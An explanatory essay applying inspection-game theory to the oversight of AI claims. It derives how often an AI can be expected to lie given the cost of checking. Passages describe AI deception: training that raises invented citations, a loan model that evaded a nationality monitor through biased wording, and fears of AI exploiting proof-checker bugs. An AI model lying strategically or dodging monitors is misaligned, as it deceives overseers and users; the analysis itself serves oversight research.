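# The cost of challenging an AI's claims and its effect on honesty

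## What a challenge is and what it costs

People who give work to an AI system get back statements that the system presents as true, such as a citation, a test result or the total of a column of figures. Each such statement or piece of work is a *claim*. The *overseer* is the person who receives the claim, or another system acting for people. An overseer can accept a claim or *challenge* it, which means disputing it and sending it for a check. The check ends in a *verdict* that the claim is true or false, and the verdict may be mistaken. Because challenges have a cost, overseers make fewer of them than they would if checking were free, so false claims can go unchallenged. Game theorists and economists have worked on this problem since the 1960s, mostly with weapons inspectors, tax auditors and police in mind. Their central finding is that the cost of a check largely determines how much cheating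 to expect.

One example, with invented figures, will serve throughout. An AI assistant delivers 1,000 claims a week to a single overseer in a research office. Checking a claim takes ten minutes on average, so checking all of them would take about 167 hours. An overseer who did nothing else for forty hours could check 240. The overseer therefore has to accept at least 760 claims a week without checking them, and the assistant's honesty on those depends on something other than being checked. Any scheme for overseeing AI work has to deal with a shortfall of this kind.

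### From weapons inspectors to AI

The mathematical study of costly checking began with arms control. An inspection game is a model in which one party checks whether another is meeting an obligation, such as a treaty, that the other might gain by breaking. Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues (1996), in *Inspection games in arms control and disarmament*, date the first phase of this work to roughly 1961 to 1968, when it mainly concerned a ban on nuclear tests. Later phases dealt with the accounting of nuclear material and with treaties on missiles, conventional forces and chemical weapons. By 2002, when Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir published their survey *Inspection games*, the same models also covered financial auditing, insurance and environmental surveillance.

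Becker (1974) gave an economic account of crime in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968. He proposed that a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. On this account, offenders have the same basic motivation as other people but different costs and benefits. Because catching offenders uses up resources, Becker also asked how many offences a society should permit. In his model, society chooses how much to spend on enforcement. Overseers of AI are usually in the position of the inspector in an inspection game, a player who may decide that a particular check is not worth the effort.

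AI researchers call their version of the problem scalable oversight, meaning how to supervise systems whose work people cannot easily assess. In one well-known proposal, called debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a human judge. *The Oversight Game* (2025) contrasts that passive judge with a human who decides strategically when to oversee. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) combine the two older traditions in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*. They start from Becker and train one language model to write code and another to audit it, with payoffs taken from the inspection game. The comparison with treaties is limited because many of the classic models end the game when the inspector finds a violation, while an AI assistant goes on making claims and its developer can retrain it.

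### The three parts of the price

The direct cost of checking is the easiest to see. For seven major felonies in the United States in 1965, Becker reports public spending of about $500 per reported offence and about $2,000 per person arrested. Wages and salaries made up 85 to 90 per cent of police costs. When a person checks an AI's claims, most of the cost is likewise for their time. Becker also notes that better techniques, such as fingerprinting, make any given level of enforcement cheaper.

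A challenger may also be penalized for being wrong, as in the coding experiment by Agarwal and colleagues. Their auditor reads a program and either stays silent or writes a one-line test that should fail if the program has a bug. Under the default rewards, the auditor gains one point for catching a real bug and loses one for a valid test that fails on correct code. Ignoring some smaller terms in the reward table, the auditor can then expect to gain from speaking up only when the program is more likely wrong than right. Another set of rewards in the same experiment gives 0.75 points for a catch and takes away 1.7 for a false alarm, so the auditor needs to be roughly 70% sure there is a bug before speaking up is worthwhile.

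The remaining part is attention, meaning the later checks an overseer gives up by making this one, even when a check costs no money. Dresher's *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (1962) models an inspector who may examine only a fixed number of events, such as seismic tremors that might be secret nuclear tests. If the inspector has one inspection for two periods and uses it in the first, while the country is complying, the country is free to violate in the second. Von Stengel's *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) gives the best plan for such cases. If a violator would lose as much when caught as it would gain when undetected, the inspector should use the single inspection in the first of two periods with probability 1/3. With ten periods left, that probability falls to 1/11 because the inspection has more future uses. An overseer with 240 checks for 1,000 claims must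 likewise decide every few minutes whether to use a check or save it.

### Payoffs, best responses and equilibrium

A *payoff* is a number that measures how good an outcome is for a player, whatever the reason. Eight symbols are enough to describe the payoffs and behaviour of an overseer and an AI.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the running example |
|---|---|---|
| c | Challenge cost: what the overseer spends on one challenge, whatever the verdict | $10, for ten minutes' work |
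| b | Catch value: what the overseer gains by catching a false claim, including the loss avoided | $240 |
| a | False-accusation penalty: what the challenger loses when the verdict upholds the claim | $10 |
| g | Gain from lying: what the AI gains from a false claim that the overseer accepts | 1 point of reward |
| F | Lie penalty: what the AI loses when a verdict finds its claim false | 9 points of reward |
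| d | Detection probability: the chance that a challenge to a false claim exposes it | 0.8 |
| q | Challenge rate: the share of claims that the overseer challenges | at most 0.24 |
| p | Deception rate: the share of claims that are knowingly or strategically false | unknown |

The cost c should include both the direct cost and the overseer's attention. The $10 above covers only the direct cost, so it understates c in any week when the overseer runs out of hours and has to drop a more promising check.

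A *best response* is the choice that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the other player does. *Game Theory* (Turocy and von Stengel, 2003) describes a game between a software vendor and a customer who has agreed to licence terms. If the customer complies and the vendor does not inspect, both get 0. If the customer cheats and the vendor does not inspect, the customer gets 10 and the vendor gets −10. If the vendor inspects, it gets −1 when the customer has complied. When the customer has cheated, the customer gets −90 and the vendor gets −6. Inspecting is therefore the vendor's best response to cheating, because −6 is better than −10.

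No pair of fixed choices is stable here. If the vendor never inspects, the customer does best by cheating, and if the customer always cheats, the vendor does best by inspecting. But if the vendor always inspects, the customer complies, and the vendor then does better not to inspect. The stable outcome is a *mixed equilibrium*, a pair of rates at which neither side gains by changing its own. The vendor inspects 10% of the time, so the customer expects 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 90 = 0 from cheating, the same as from complying. The customer cheats 20% of the time, so the vendor expects −2 whether it leaves the customer alone (0.2 × −10) or inspects (0.8 × −1 + 0.2 × −6). The cheating rate rises and falls with the cost of inspecting, because it is the rate at which an inspection breaks even for the vendor.

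*Commitment* changes this outcome. The overseer sets a challenge rule, announces it in advance, and keeps to it even when a check no longer seems worthwhile. Keeping to the rule is the hard part, because when it works, the checks keep finding nothing. Game theorists call an inspector who can commit in this way a leader. In von Stengel's model, a leader can announce the same schedule of random inspections that the mixed equilibrium prescribes, and the other side then obeys the law for as long as inspections remain, whereas without the commitment it would sometimes cheat.

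### What an incentive means for a trained model

Agarwal and colleagues use "incentive" in an operational sense. A model has an incentive toward a behaviour when the training signal raises the probability of that behaviour, so none of this requires the model to weigh odds or reason about rewards.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) is about sycophancy, a model's habit of agreeing with a user's false belief, but its theorem covers any behaviour. The theorem concerns training that seeks high reward while keeping the model close to its starting point. In the ideal case, this training multiplies the starting probability of each response by e^(βr), where r is the reward for that response and β is the strength of the training, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Training therefore makes a behaviour more common exactly when the behaviour is positively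 correlated with e^(βr) in the starting model.

Suppose the assistant in the running example has no source for a statement. Before training, it invents a citation in 10% of such cases and otherwise admits that it has none. The overseer accepts the invented citations, which earn one point each, while admissions earn nothing. Training then raises the rate of invention to about 23% with β = 1 and about 45% with β = 2, without any plan to deceive. If challenges expose enough inventions to bring the average reward for inventing below the reward for admitting, training lowers the rate instead.

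The theorem describes an ideal that practical algorithms only approximate. It also concerns how training amplifies behavior a model already shows, so if a model never invents citations to begin with, there is no such behavior for training to amplify.

A mixed equilibrium can be interpreted similarly even if the players calculate nothing. Turocy and von Stengel describe large populations in which strategies that do better on average become more common. Frequent inspections reduce cheating, which makes inspection less worthwhile, and over the long run the average rates of both come close to the mixed equilibrium. Agarwal and colleagues are more cautious about trained models, pointing out that learning in such games can cycle without ever settling at the equilibrium. Both can be true, because the rates in a cycle can average out to the equilibrium, but an overseer who plans for the average may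 still face periods with far more deception.

### Deception and honest error

False claims also come from ignorance. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a lie as a statement that contradicts the speaker's own belief, made with the intent that the listener accept it as true. Inaccuracy means holding a false belief, so a model that sincerely repeats a wrong date is inaccurate but honest. Accuracy and honesty can move in opposite directions. Across 27 models, all now old, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest under pressure (−0.60). Models may therefore make fewer false claims only because they know more.

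A verdict shows whether a claim is true, but a model lies only when its claim contradicts what it believes. Ren and colleagues infer belief by asking the model the same question three more times without any pressure to lie, then looking for a contradiction. An overseer checking a finished citation rarely has those other answers. Even a contradiction is weaker evidence than it looks, because a prompt can sometimes change what a model appears to believe, as *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) shows. Under the rubric in *Confidently Deceptive* (2026), a misread option or a miscalculation is ordinary error unless separate evidence points to an attempt to mislead. The rubric also classes true statements as deceptive when a model deliberately frames them to leave a false impression, which a check for truth alone would miss.

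Smith and colleagues distinguish levels of deception using examples from animals and people. A stick insect's body misleads predators whatever the insect does. A dog may whine at the door because whining has got it into the garden before, without considering what its owner believes. A poker player bluffs to influence what the opponent believes. They also discuss a model that learned to assess loan applications. Its rewards favoured certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model began describing the disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which the monitor didn't catch. Smith and colleagues think this was more likely a learned reflex than a plan, but say it would take further investigation to tell.

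Whether a model intends to deceive matters less to someone who sets the cost of challenges than to someone building a lie detector, because even a reflex that reward has strengthened will respond to a change in the reward. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) uses a definition of deception that suits this purpose because it doesn't mention intent. It defines deception as a misrepresentation that brings about some behaviour in the recipient, typically to the deceiver's benefit. This excludes hallucination, where a model simply produces incorrect information. "Strategically" in the definition of p has the same broad sense.

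The deception rate p is hard to measure in practice. Suppose the overseer checks 240 claims at random and 24 are judged false. If d is 0.8 and no true claims are wrongly condemned, the sample probably holds about 30 false claims, or 12.5%. Depending on how many of those are honest mistakes, p could be anywhere from zero to 12.5%. It could even be higher, because d will be lower for falsehoods that training has shaped to survive checks than for honest mistakes.

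## Estimating how much deception to expect

The deception rate p is hard to measure, but an overseer can use the inspection game to estimate it from the challenge cost c, the catch value b and the false-accusation penalty a, which are easier to know. The estimate is the deception rate at which neither side has a reason to change its strategy. The formula does not include the penalty for lying, which is the theory's most surprising and most disputed feature.

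### The game

The AI makes a single claim and can either tell the truth or lie. The overseer accepts or challenges the claim without knowing which the AI did. We assume for now that a challenge always reveals whether the claim is true. Each cell gives the AI's payoff first and the overseer's second.

| | Overseer challenges | Overseer accepts |
|---|---|---|
| AI lies | −F, b − c | g, 0 |
| AI is honest | 0, −c − a | 0, 0 |

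The overseer's payoffs are relative to accepting the claim. An accepted lie does harm, but b already includes that harm as a loss avoided, so the table lists 0 for an accepted lie to avoid counting the harm twice.

If b exceeds c and the overseer loses something by challenging an honest claim, the best responses form a cycle, as in the software vendor's game, so no cell is stable.

The cycle disappears at two extremes. If the overseer loses more by checking a claim than it gains by catching a lie, it never challenges and the AI always lies. If the overseer loses nothing by checking a claim or making a false accusation, it can challenge every claim, and the AI stays honest. Most real schemes fall between these extremes.

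### The two break-even rates

Suppose the AI lies in a share p of its claims. A challenge then brings the overseer b − c with probability p and −(c + a) with probability 1 − p, while accepting brings 0. The overseer is indifferent when p(b − c) = (1 − p)(c + a). Collecting the terms in p gives p(b + a) = c + a, and so

p* = (c + a)/(b + a).

If the AI lies more often than this, the average challenge is worth the effort and the overseer should make more of them, but if it lies less often, the overseer should make fewer.

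The AI's side works the same way. When the overseer challenges a share q of claims, a lie brings g with probability 1 − q and −F with probability q, against 0 for honesty. The AI is indifferent when (1 − q)g = qF, which gives

q* = g/(g + F).

With c = 1, b = 20, a = 0, g = 1 and F = 9, the AI lies 5% of the time and the overseer challenges 10% of claims. The table changes one payoff at a time.

| Case | Deception rate p* | Challenge rate q* |
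|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 5% | 10% |
| Challenge cost doubles (c = 2) | 10% | 10% |
| Catch value doubles (b = 40) | 2.5% | 10% |
| Each false accusation costs as much as a check (a = 1) | 9.5% | 10% |
| Lie penalty rises to 19, which doubles g + F | 5% | 5% |
| Gain from lying doubles (g = 2) | 5% | 18% |

Changes to the overseer's payoffs affect only the deception rate, and changes to the AI's payoffs affect only the challenge rate. This is because the AI's deception rate must leave the overseer indifferent, and only the overseer's payoffs determine which rate does so.

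### Applying the formula to the research office

The overseer in the running example works with imperfect checks, which expose a lie with probability d = 0.8. When a check misses a lie, the verdict upholds the claim and the overseer pays the false-accusation penalty as well. Working through the same steps, both rates turn out to be the earlier ones divided by d:

p* = (c + a)/(d(b + a)) and q* = g/(d(g + F)).

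With c = $10, b = $240 and a = $10, the predicted deception rate is 10%, and with g = 1 and F = 9 the predicted challenge rate is 12.5%. That means 125 challenges a week, or about 21 hours' work. Of the 100 false claims in a typical week, the overseer would challenge 12 or 13 and expose 10, and the other 90 would go undetected.

An overseer can compare this prediction with a measured rate, such as the earlier random sample's estimate that 12.5% of claims are false. At that rate, one more challenge brings in about $5 more than it costs, so more checking would be worthwhile if the overseer had time for it.

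The comparison is also evidence about why the claims are false. An overseer who checks 240 claims in 1,000 challenges nearly twice the share needed to remove the incentive to lie. If the false rate still stays at 12.5%, strategic lying is a poor explanation, unless the lies are much harder to expose than other false claims. At a 24% challenge rate, lying benefits the AI only if d is below about 0.42. Honest mistakes would explain the rate better, as would a training process that never receives the verdicts.

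If catching an honest mistake is worth as much to the overseer as catching a lie, the formula gives the share of false claims, mistakes and lies combined, at which the overseer breaks even. In the running example that share is 10%, so an assistant that makes honest mistakes in 4% of its claims would lie in about 6%. An assistant that made fewer mistakes could lie more often before a random check became worthwhile. The formula therefore gives an upper limit on p whenever some false claims are honest mistakes.

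### Why heavier penalties may not reduce lying

The result about penalties is best known from Tsebelis (1989), *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*. Someone without an umbrella who is deciding whether to go out needs only the probability of rain, which doesn't depend on the decision. A driver deciding whether to speed faces a different problem, because the police respond to how many people speed. Tsebelis calls the mistake of treating a rational opponent like the weather the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, after the castaway who believed he was alone until he found a footprint. Becker's model of crime is one of the paper's targets, because it predicts that a higher fine reduces offences at a given chance of detection.

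In Tsebelis's game, a higher fine leaves the rate of offending unchanged at equilibrium and lowers the rate of enforcement. Suppose, in the example above, the lie penalty rises from 9 to 19 while the overseer still challenges 10% of claims. The expected payoff from a lie is now 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 19 = −1, so the AI stops lying. Challenges then find no lies, and each one lowers the overseer's payoff by 1, so the overseer challenges less often. Once the challenge rate drops below 5%, the expected payoff from lying is positive again. At the new equilibrium, the deception rate is 5%, as before, and the challenge rate is 5%.

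The heavier penalty is still somewhat useful, because the overseer does half as much checking for the same deception rate. But with fewer challenges, undetected lies rise slightly, from 4.5% of all claims to 4.75%.

Tsebelis finds the same for rewards. If the authorities make obeying the law more attractive, offending at equilibrium stays the same and enforcement falls. For the research assistant, the equivalent would be extra reward for admitting that a statement has no source. By this argument, that too would save the overseer work without reducing the number of invented citations. Tsebelis advises anyone who wants less offending to change the monitor's payoffs, which here means lowering c or a, or raising b.

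Raising the penalty for lying stops reducing deception only once the overseer can reach q*, the challenge rate needed to deter lies. The overseer in the research office can challenge at most 24% of claims. With a lie penalty of 3, deterring lies would take a challenge rate of 31%, so the AI would always gain by lying and would lie whenever it could. Raising the penalty to 9 would lower the required rate to 12.5% and the deception rate to 10%. Raising it further to 19 would save the overseer time but would not reduce deception any further. Tsebelis's argument therefore doesn't show that raising a weak penalty is useless.

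Tsebelis argues that the result does not require very clever players. It holds approximately when each side knows its own payoffs but is slightly unsure of the other's, and also when people switch to whichever behaviour has recently worked better. As evidence, Tsebelis cites a 1978 review for the National Academy of Sciences, which concluded that existing studies could not confirm that penalties deter crime. This is weak support, because we would also expect studies of noisy crime statistics to miss a modest effect, and some later field studies did find an effect.

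### Objections to the penalty result

The journal that had published Tsebelis's article printed two criticisms and a reply the following year, as Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis (1990), *Crime and Punishment: Are One-Shot, Two-Person Games Enough?*

Bianco objected that police and public meet repeatedly, while the model has them meet once. In a repeated game, the two sides can reach an understanding in which the public obeys the law as long as the police do not inspect. Both gain, since the public avoids punishment and the police save the cost of inspecting. A higher penalty can then reduce crime, because it makes such an understanding possible with fewer meetings. Tsebelis considered such arrangements unrealistic. Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, agree, and think they are plausible only in small towns with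 few police officers.

That reply is less convincing for AI oversight, because one overseer and one assistant who exchange 1,000 claims a week are closer to the small town than to a large city. But an understanding of this kind depends on the overseer finding out when the AI breaks it, and an overseer who has stopped checking may never find out. It seems most likely to work where false claims become obvious later, as when a program crashes, and least likely to work for a citation that nobody looks up.

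Ordeshook objected that two players are too few and that the article contains technical errors. At least one of Tsebelis's theorems is wrong as stated, because a two-player game without a stable pure outcome can have more than one mixed equilibrium. Listing one of a player's options twice is enough to create many. This error affects Tsebelis's extension to several kinds of crime, but the two-by-two game has a single equilibrium and the formulas for it are correct.

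In many AI schemes, a developer sets the penalties, a hired reviewer checks the AI's claims, and a user suffers from the lies that get through. The b in the formula is then what the reviewer personally gains from catching a lie. If an accepted lie costs the user $240 but catching one earns the reviewer only $40 in bonus or reputation, the research office should expect a deception rate of 50% instead of 10%.

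Tsebelis also argues that the result holds when one side moves first. This depends on the police reducing enforcement as soon as offending falls. An inspector who can commit to a schedule, like the leader in von Stengel's model, does not reduce enforcement, so the argument fails in that case.

### What happened in the laboratory

Rauhut tested the penalty result with 196 students in Leipzig. Participants earned money in a quiz, then played 30 rounds as either potential thieves or inspectors. In each round, two potential thieves could take money from each other, and each had a separate inspector. A theft gained the thief 5 points and cost the victim 10. An inspection cost 5 points and earned the inspector 10 if it uncovered a theft. A caught thief was fined 6 points in half of the rounds and 25 in the other half. Some participants faced the lower fine first, and others the higher.

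With these payoffs, the equilibrium theft rate is 5/10 = 50% under either punishment, while the inspection rate should drop from 5/6 (83%) to 5/25 (20%). The table compares these predictions with the results Rauhut and Junker report. The observed figures are ranges covering the middle half of the round-by-round averages.

| | Equilibrium | Observed, light punishment first | Observed, heavy punishment first |
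|---|---|---|---|
| Theft, light punishment | 50% | 54–66% | 64–72% |
| Theft, heavy punishment | 50% | 33–46% | 44–52% |
| Inspection, light punishment | 83% | 48–56% | 54–64% |
| Inspection, heavy punishment | 20% | 31–40% | 42–56% |

Heavier punishment reduced inspections, as the theory predicts, but it also reduced theft. In Rauhut's (2006) slides, *Crime and Punishment. Experimental Evidence on the Inspection Game*, theft fell by 21 percentage points and inspection by 15, whereas the equilibrium predicts drops of 0 and 63. The abstract of Rauhut (2009), *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, reports the same overall result and adds that people learn only slowly in this situation. The slides and the two articles describe the same design and number of subjects, so they should probably count as one experiment.

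The payoffs suggest that theft fell because it became unprofitable. Under the light punishment, inspectors checked so seldom that a theft gained 1 to 2 points on average. Under the heavy punishment, they still checked far more often than the theory predicts, so a theft lost about 3 to 9 points on average. Stealing less was a sensible response, although many participants kept stealing at a loss.

Rauhut and Junker then built simulated players who respond to their own past experience. Without random errors, the rates swung widely around the equilibrium but matched it on average. As random errors increased, the swings shrank and punishment began to deter theft. The simulation best matched the students' behavior when about half of each decision was random. Rauhut and Junker acknowledge that the kind of randomness they chose drives the results, so the match is suggestive at best. We can be more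 confident in their general point that punishment deterred theft here because people played less cleverly than the theory assumes.

In AI oversight, a heavier penalty for lying will therefore probably reduce deception at first, and perhaps for a long time if the overseers are people who are slow to change their habits. The reduction may not last as long if the overseer is another AI system whose training rewards profitable checks, because it may cut back on checking much faster than students did in 15 rounds.

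Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, tested the other half of the theory by changing the inspectors' incentives. In this experiment, 200 subjects again played either inspectors or citizens who could steal from each other. Stronger incentives to inspect led to less crime, as the formula for p* predicts, but also to more inspections, where the theory predicts no change. Participants again responded to their own payoffs more than they would at equilibrium. The result is somewhat reassuring for designers, because improving the inspectors' payoffs reduced crime as predicted even though the players were not fully strategic.

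In another experiment, Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues (2014, *Encouraging Compliance*) compared fines for people who break a standard with bonuses for people who comply. They write that standard theory predicts fines will deter violations and bonuses will encourage violations. Fines did deter violations in the experiment, which seems at first to contradict Tsebelis.

Theory can predict an effect here if the money passes between the two players, so a designer has to know who receives a penalty before predicting what it will do. When the inspector receives the fine, a larger fine raises b and lowers p*. When the inspector pays a bonus to everyone who passes an inspection, the bonus raises p*, as the false-accusation penalty a does. In the starting case above, a fine of 20 paid to the overseer would double b and halve deception from 5% to 2.5%, while a bonus of 1 paid by the overseer would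 nearly double it to 9.5%.

### The same formula with an AI auditor

Agarwal and colleagues derive the equilibrium between a solver model that produces answers and an auditor model. The auditor's reward for a catch, penalty for a false alarm and cost per audit correspond to b, a and c. They state their result as the share of good answers, (b − c)/(b + a), so the share of bad answers is (c + a)/(b + a), the same as p*.

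With c = 0, the formula gives 50% for the default rewards in their coding experiment and about 69% for the other set. When these shares of the programs are bad, the auditor breaks even by speaking up. They would be the equilibrium shares if the auditor knew nothing about individual programs. But the auditor reads each program before deciding, so the figures only indicate how much the balance of rewards can matter.

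Agarwal and colleagues derive a different challenge rate because they assume that the solver gets some benefit from a bad answer even if the auditor catches it. They are thinking of training on human feedback, which can push a model toward plausible wrong answers when it should admit uncertainty. Under this assumption, lying breaks even when the audit rate times the loss from being caught (F) equals the benefit (g), so q* = g/F. With g = 1 and F = 9, the rate is 11%, compared with 10% if a caught lie brings no benefit.

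The gap between the two formulas widens as the penalty F shrinks. When F equals the gain g, the earlier formula calls for challenging half of all claims, while the formula of Agarwal and colleagues calls for challenging all of them. If F is smaller than g, a solver that keeps its gain when caught will lie even if it expects every claim to be challenged. Rauhut's thieves also kept their gain, the 5 points they stole, even when they were punished.

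Which formula to use depends on how the training assigns reward. If a verdict of "false" replaces whatever the claim would have earned, g/(g + F) applies. If users rate an answer highly and a later audit subtracts points, the model keeps its gain and g/F applies. An overseer who is unsure should use g/F, because it calls for more checking.

Because learning may never settle at this equilibrium, Agarwal and colleagues propose adjusting the rewards during training so that the solver stays mostly honest and the auditor rarely needs to step in.

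### When buyers test the models they buy

*Machine Learning Model Trading with Verification under Information Asymmetry* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to companies that sell trained models, where the seller rather than the model may lie. The seller advertises models of different quality at different prices. After the buyer orders one, the seller can deliver it or substitute a worse model that costs less to supply. Before paying, the buyer can test the delivered model on data that cost money to collect.

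If the test never erred, the buyer's and seller's payoffs would match those of the inspection game with a = 0. The challenge cost c is the price of the test data. The catch value b is the overpayment the buyer avoids, which is the price minus what the worse model is worth to the buyer. The seller saves the difference in supply cost if a switch to the worse model goes undetected, and loses the profit on an honest sale if the buyer rejects the model. At equilibrium, the seller would cheat with probability c/b.

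Real tests make errors, and Li and colleagues account for this in their analysis. Suppose a seller promises a model that answers 90% of questions correctly but delivers one that answers 70%. A buyer who tries 20 questions and accepts any model with at least 16 right answers will reject the substitute about 76% of the time and the genuine model about 4% of the time. Li and colleagues find that the probability of deception falls as verification becomes more accurate and rises as it becomes more expensive. Affordable verification leaves both the buyer and the seller better off.

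The model also includes a rule that hides the buyer's order from the seller, which is meant to stop sellers from treating some buyers worse than others. In the model, the rule discourages buyers from testing, so sellers cheat more and neither side benefits. The rule doesn't change the price of a test, but it increases deception much as a higher price would.

A more accurate test usually costs more because it needs more data. The higher cost raises the deception rate, while the better accuracy lowers it. Ignoring wrongful rejections, the rate is roughly c/(db). A test that already catches 76% of bad models can increase its detection rate by at most about a third, so if the larger test costs twice as much, deception should go up.

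## Making claims cheaper to check

If an overseer cannot commit to a challenge rule, the AI can lie up to the break-even rate, which depends on the overseer's payoffs. The challenge cost c is usually the easiest of these to improve, because the catch value b mostly reflects how much harm a false claim does, which a designer can rarely change. In the research office, each dollar cut from the cost of a check lowers the predicted deception rate by half a percentage point. Cutting the cost from $10 to $1, or one minute's work, lowers the predicted rate from 10% to 5.5%. The overseer could then check all 1,000 claims in about 17 hours.

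The false-accusation penalty limits this gain. Even a free check would leave the predicted rate at 5%, because the overseer would still lose $10 for each failed challenge. Without that penalty, the same cut in cost would lower the rate from 5.2% to 0.5%.

### Evidence a machine can check

The clearest example comes from mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, found with Anthropic's AI, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a small program called the kernel checks every step against the rules of logic. Someone who read a line every ten seconds, forty hours a week, would need more than twenty years to read it all. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one program checked it in 3 minutes 15 seconds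 on 64 processor threads. A second, independently written program took about 28 minutes on 80 threads. The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

The check was easy because the claimant had done extra work to make it so. That work used to take a lot of labor. People spent about 20 work-years on the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture on packing spheres (Hales, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, 2026). In 2026 Anthropic's AI produced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Mathematicians cannot verify every result they use, so they tend to rely on authors they know and journals they trust. A formal proof lets them build on a result wherever it appeared (Simons Foundation, *From Trust to Verification*, 2026).

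OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 was more mixed. The company posted 722 manuscripts by an internal model, reporting progress on 372 problems, and withdrew three the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated the argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) notes that about 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but these three did not. This is weak evidence for Lean, because all three withdrawals resulted from one mistake, and a single mistake was more likely than not to occur in a paper without code. A better reason to trust the code is that a proof that depends on a wrong sign will not compile.

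### What people still have to check

The kernel confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but someone still has to confirm that the statement means what its author intended. Xena, a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, stating that no natural numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Lean counts zero as a natural number, so the statement is false because the equation holds when a, b and c are all zero. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed but would reject any proof of it. The opposite mistake is more dangerous for an overseer. If a statement assumes a condition that nothing can satisfy, it is trivially true, and the kernel will accept a proof of it.

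How much a person has to read varies enormously. In Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, the Riemann hypothesis takes one line to state, using definitions that experts had already vetted. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) reported a formal statement more than a year before the proof appeared, so neither the people nor the AI whose proof was being tested wrote it. A proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needs over 10,000 lines of definitions that Mathlib lacks. For the classification of finite simple groups, the crucial definitions are in about 5,600 lines of an AI-generated library, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate of them carefully. In cases like these, reading the statement may be the main work of a challenge.

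An overseer can also mistake the presence of code for evidence that a paper's main claim has been checked. Four days after OpenAI's release, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) put the share of results with a complete Lean certificate at 42%, but added that no one had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. A month later, Xena reported that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, but an overseer who accepted every paper with code attached would have accepted about 13% of the main claims unchecked.

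Running the check can also require a lot of memory. Xena describes an attempt to compile the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that quickly ran out of memory. Anthropic then lent a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, so the person checking the claim depended on the claimant's equipment. The Riemann proof was easier for outsiders to check because they could download an exported version and run the check with about 50 gigabytes of memory.

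Finally, the overseer has to trust the checker. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a spike in bugs found in Lean's kernel and other checkers in 2026, as AI models became good at finding them. Some people worried that an AI might exploit such a bug instead of proving the theorem, though Breitner had not seen an agent try this without being asked to. Breitner responded by writing a checker with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof. Writing such a checker takes a lot of work, but it adds little to the effort of any one challenge because every later proof can use the same checker.

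A check can also establish that a claim is true without explaining why. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, confirmed the proof by machine within a day, but Rubinstein's draft guide for human readers runs to 265 pages and still relies on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove. This gap matters to a mathematician who wants to use the ideas, though an overseer who only has to accept or reject the claim can ignore it.

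Most claims have no formal proof, but the same division of labour can work for them. The research office could require the assistant to attach an exact quotation and a page number to every citation. A program would check that the quotation appears on that page, and the overseer would judge whether it supports the claim. Checking a citation this way might take the overseer one minute instead of ten. The program would catch invented sources, but a careful reader would still have to catch real quotations used misleadingly.

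### Narrowing a dispute by halving

Some claims report the result of a computation that is too long for the overseer to repeat. If two parties have run it and disagree about the result, a referee can settle the dispute by re-executing a single step. *opML* (Conway, So and colleagues, 2024) applies this method to the output of machine-learning models. The referee is a program on a blockchain, where computation is too expensive to run a whole model.

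Suppose the computation has 1,048,576 steps. The submitter and the challenger agree on the starting state and disagree on the final one. The challenger states what the computer's memory should contain after step 524,288, and the submitter agrees or disagrees. If they agree, the first disagreement is in the second half; otherwise, it is in the first. Each round halves the disputed stretch, so after 20 rounds only one step remains. The referee executes that step and sees who was right. Comparing three intermediate states per round instead of one would reduce the 20 rounds to 10.

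The method works only under certain conditions:

- Both parties must start from the same state and get identical results when they follow the same steps. Ordinary computer arithmetic can violate this, because rounding makes (a + b) + c differ slightly from a + (b + c) and different machines may add in different orders. Conway and colleagues use fixed-precision numbers and software that rounds identically everywhere, at some cost in speed or accuracy.
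- The data must be available to everyone, and both sides must answer in time. A party that stops responding has to lose by default.
- At least one honest party must check the result and challenge it before the deadline.

The last condition takes the most work to meet. Halving leaves the referee very little work in settling a dispute, but the challenger must first run the whole computation to discover that anything is wrong. In the model of Conway and colleagues, the submitter cheats with probability C/(R + L), where C is the cost of running the computation, R is the reward for a successful challenge and L is the loss from an undetected error. This is the inspection-game formula again, and it does not include the referee's cost.

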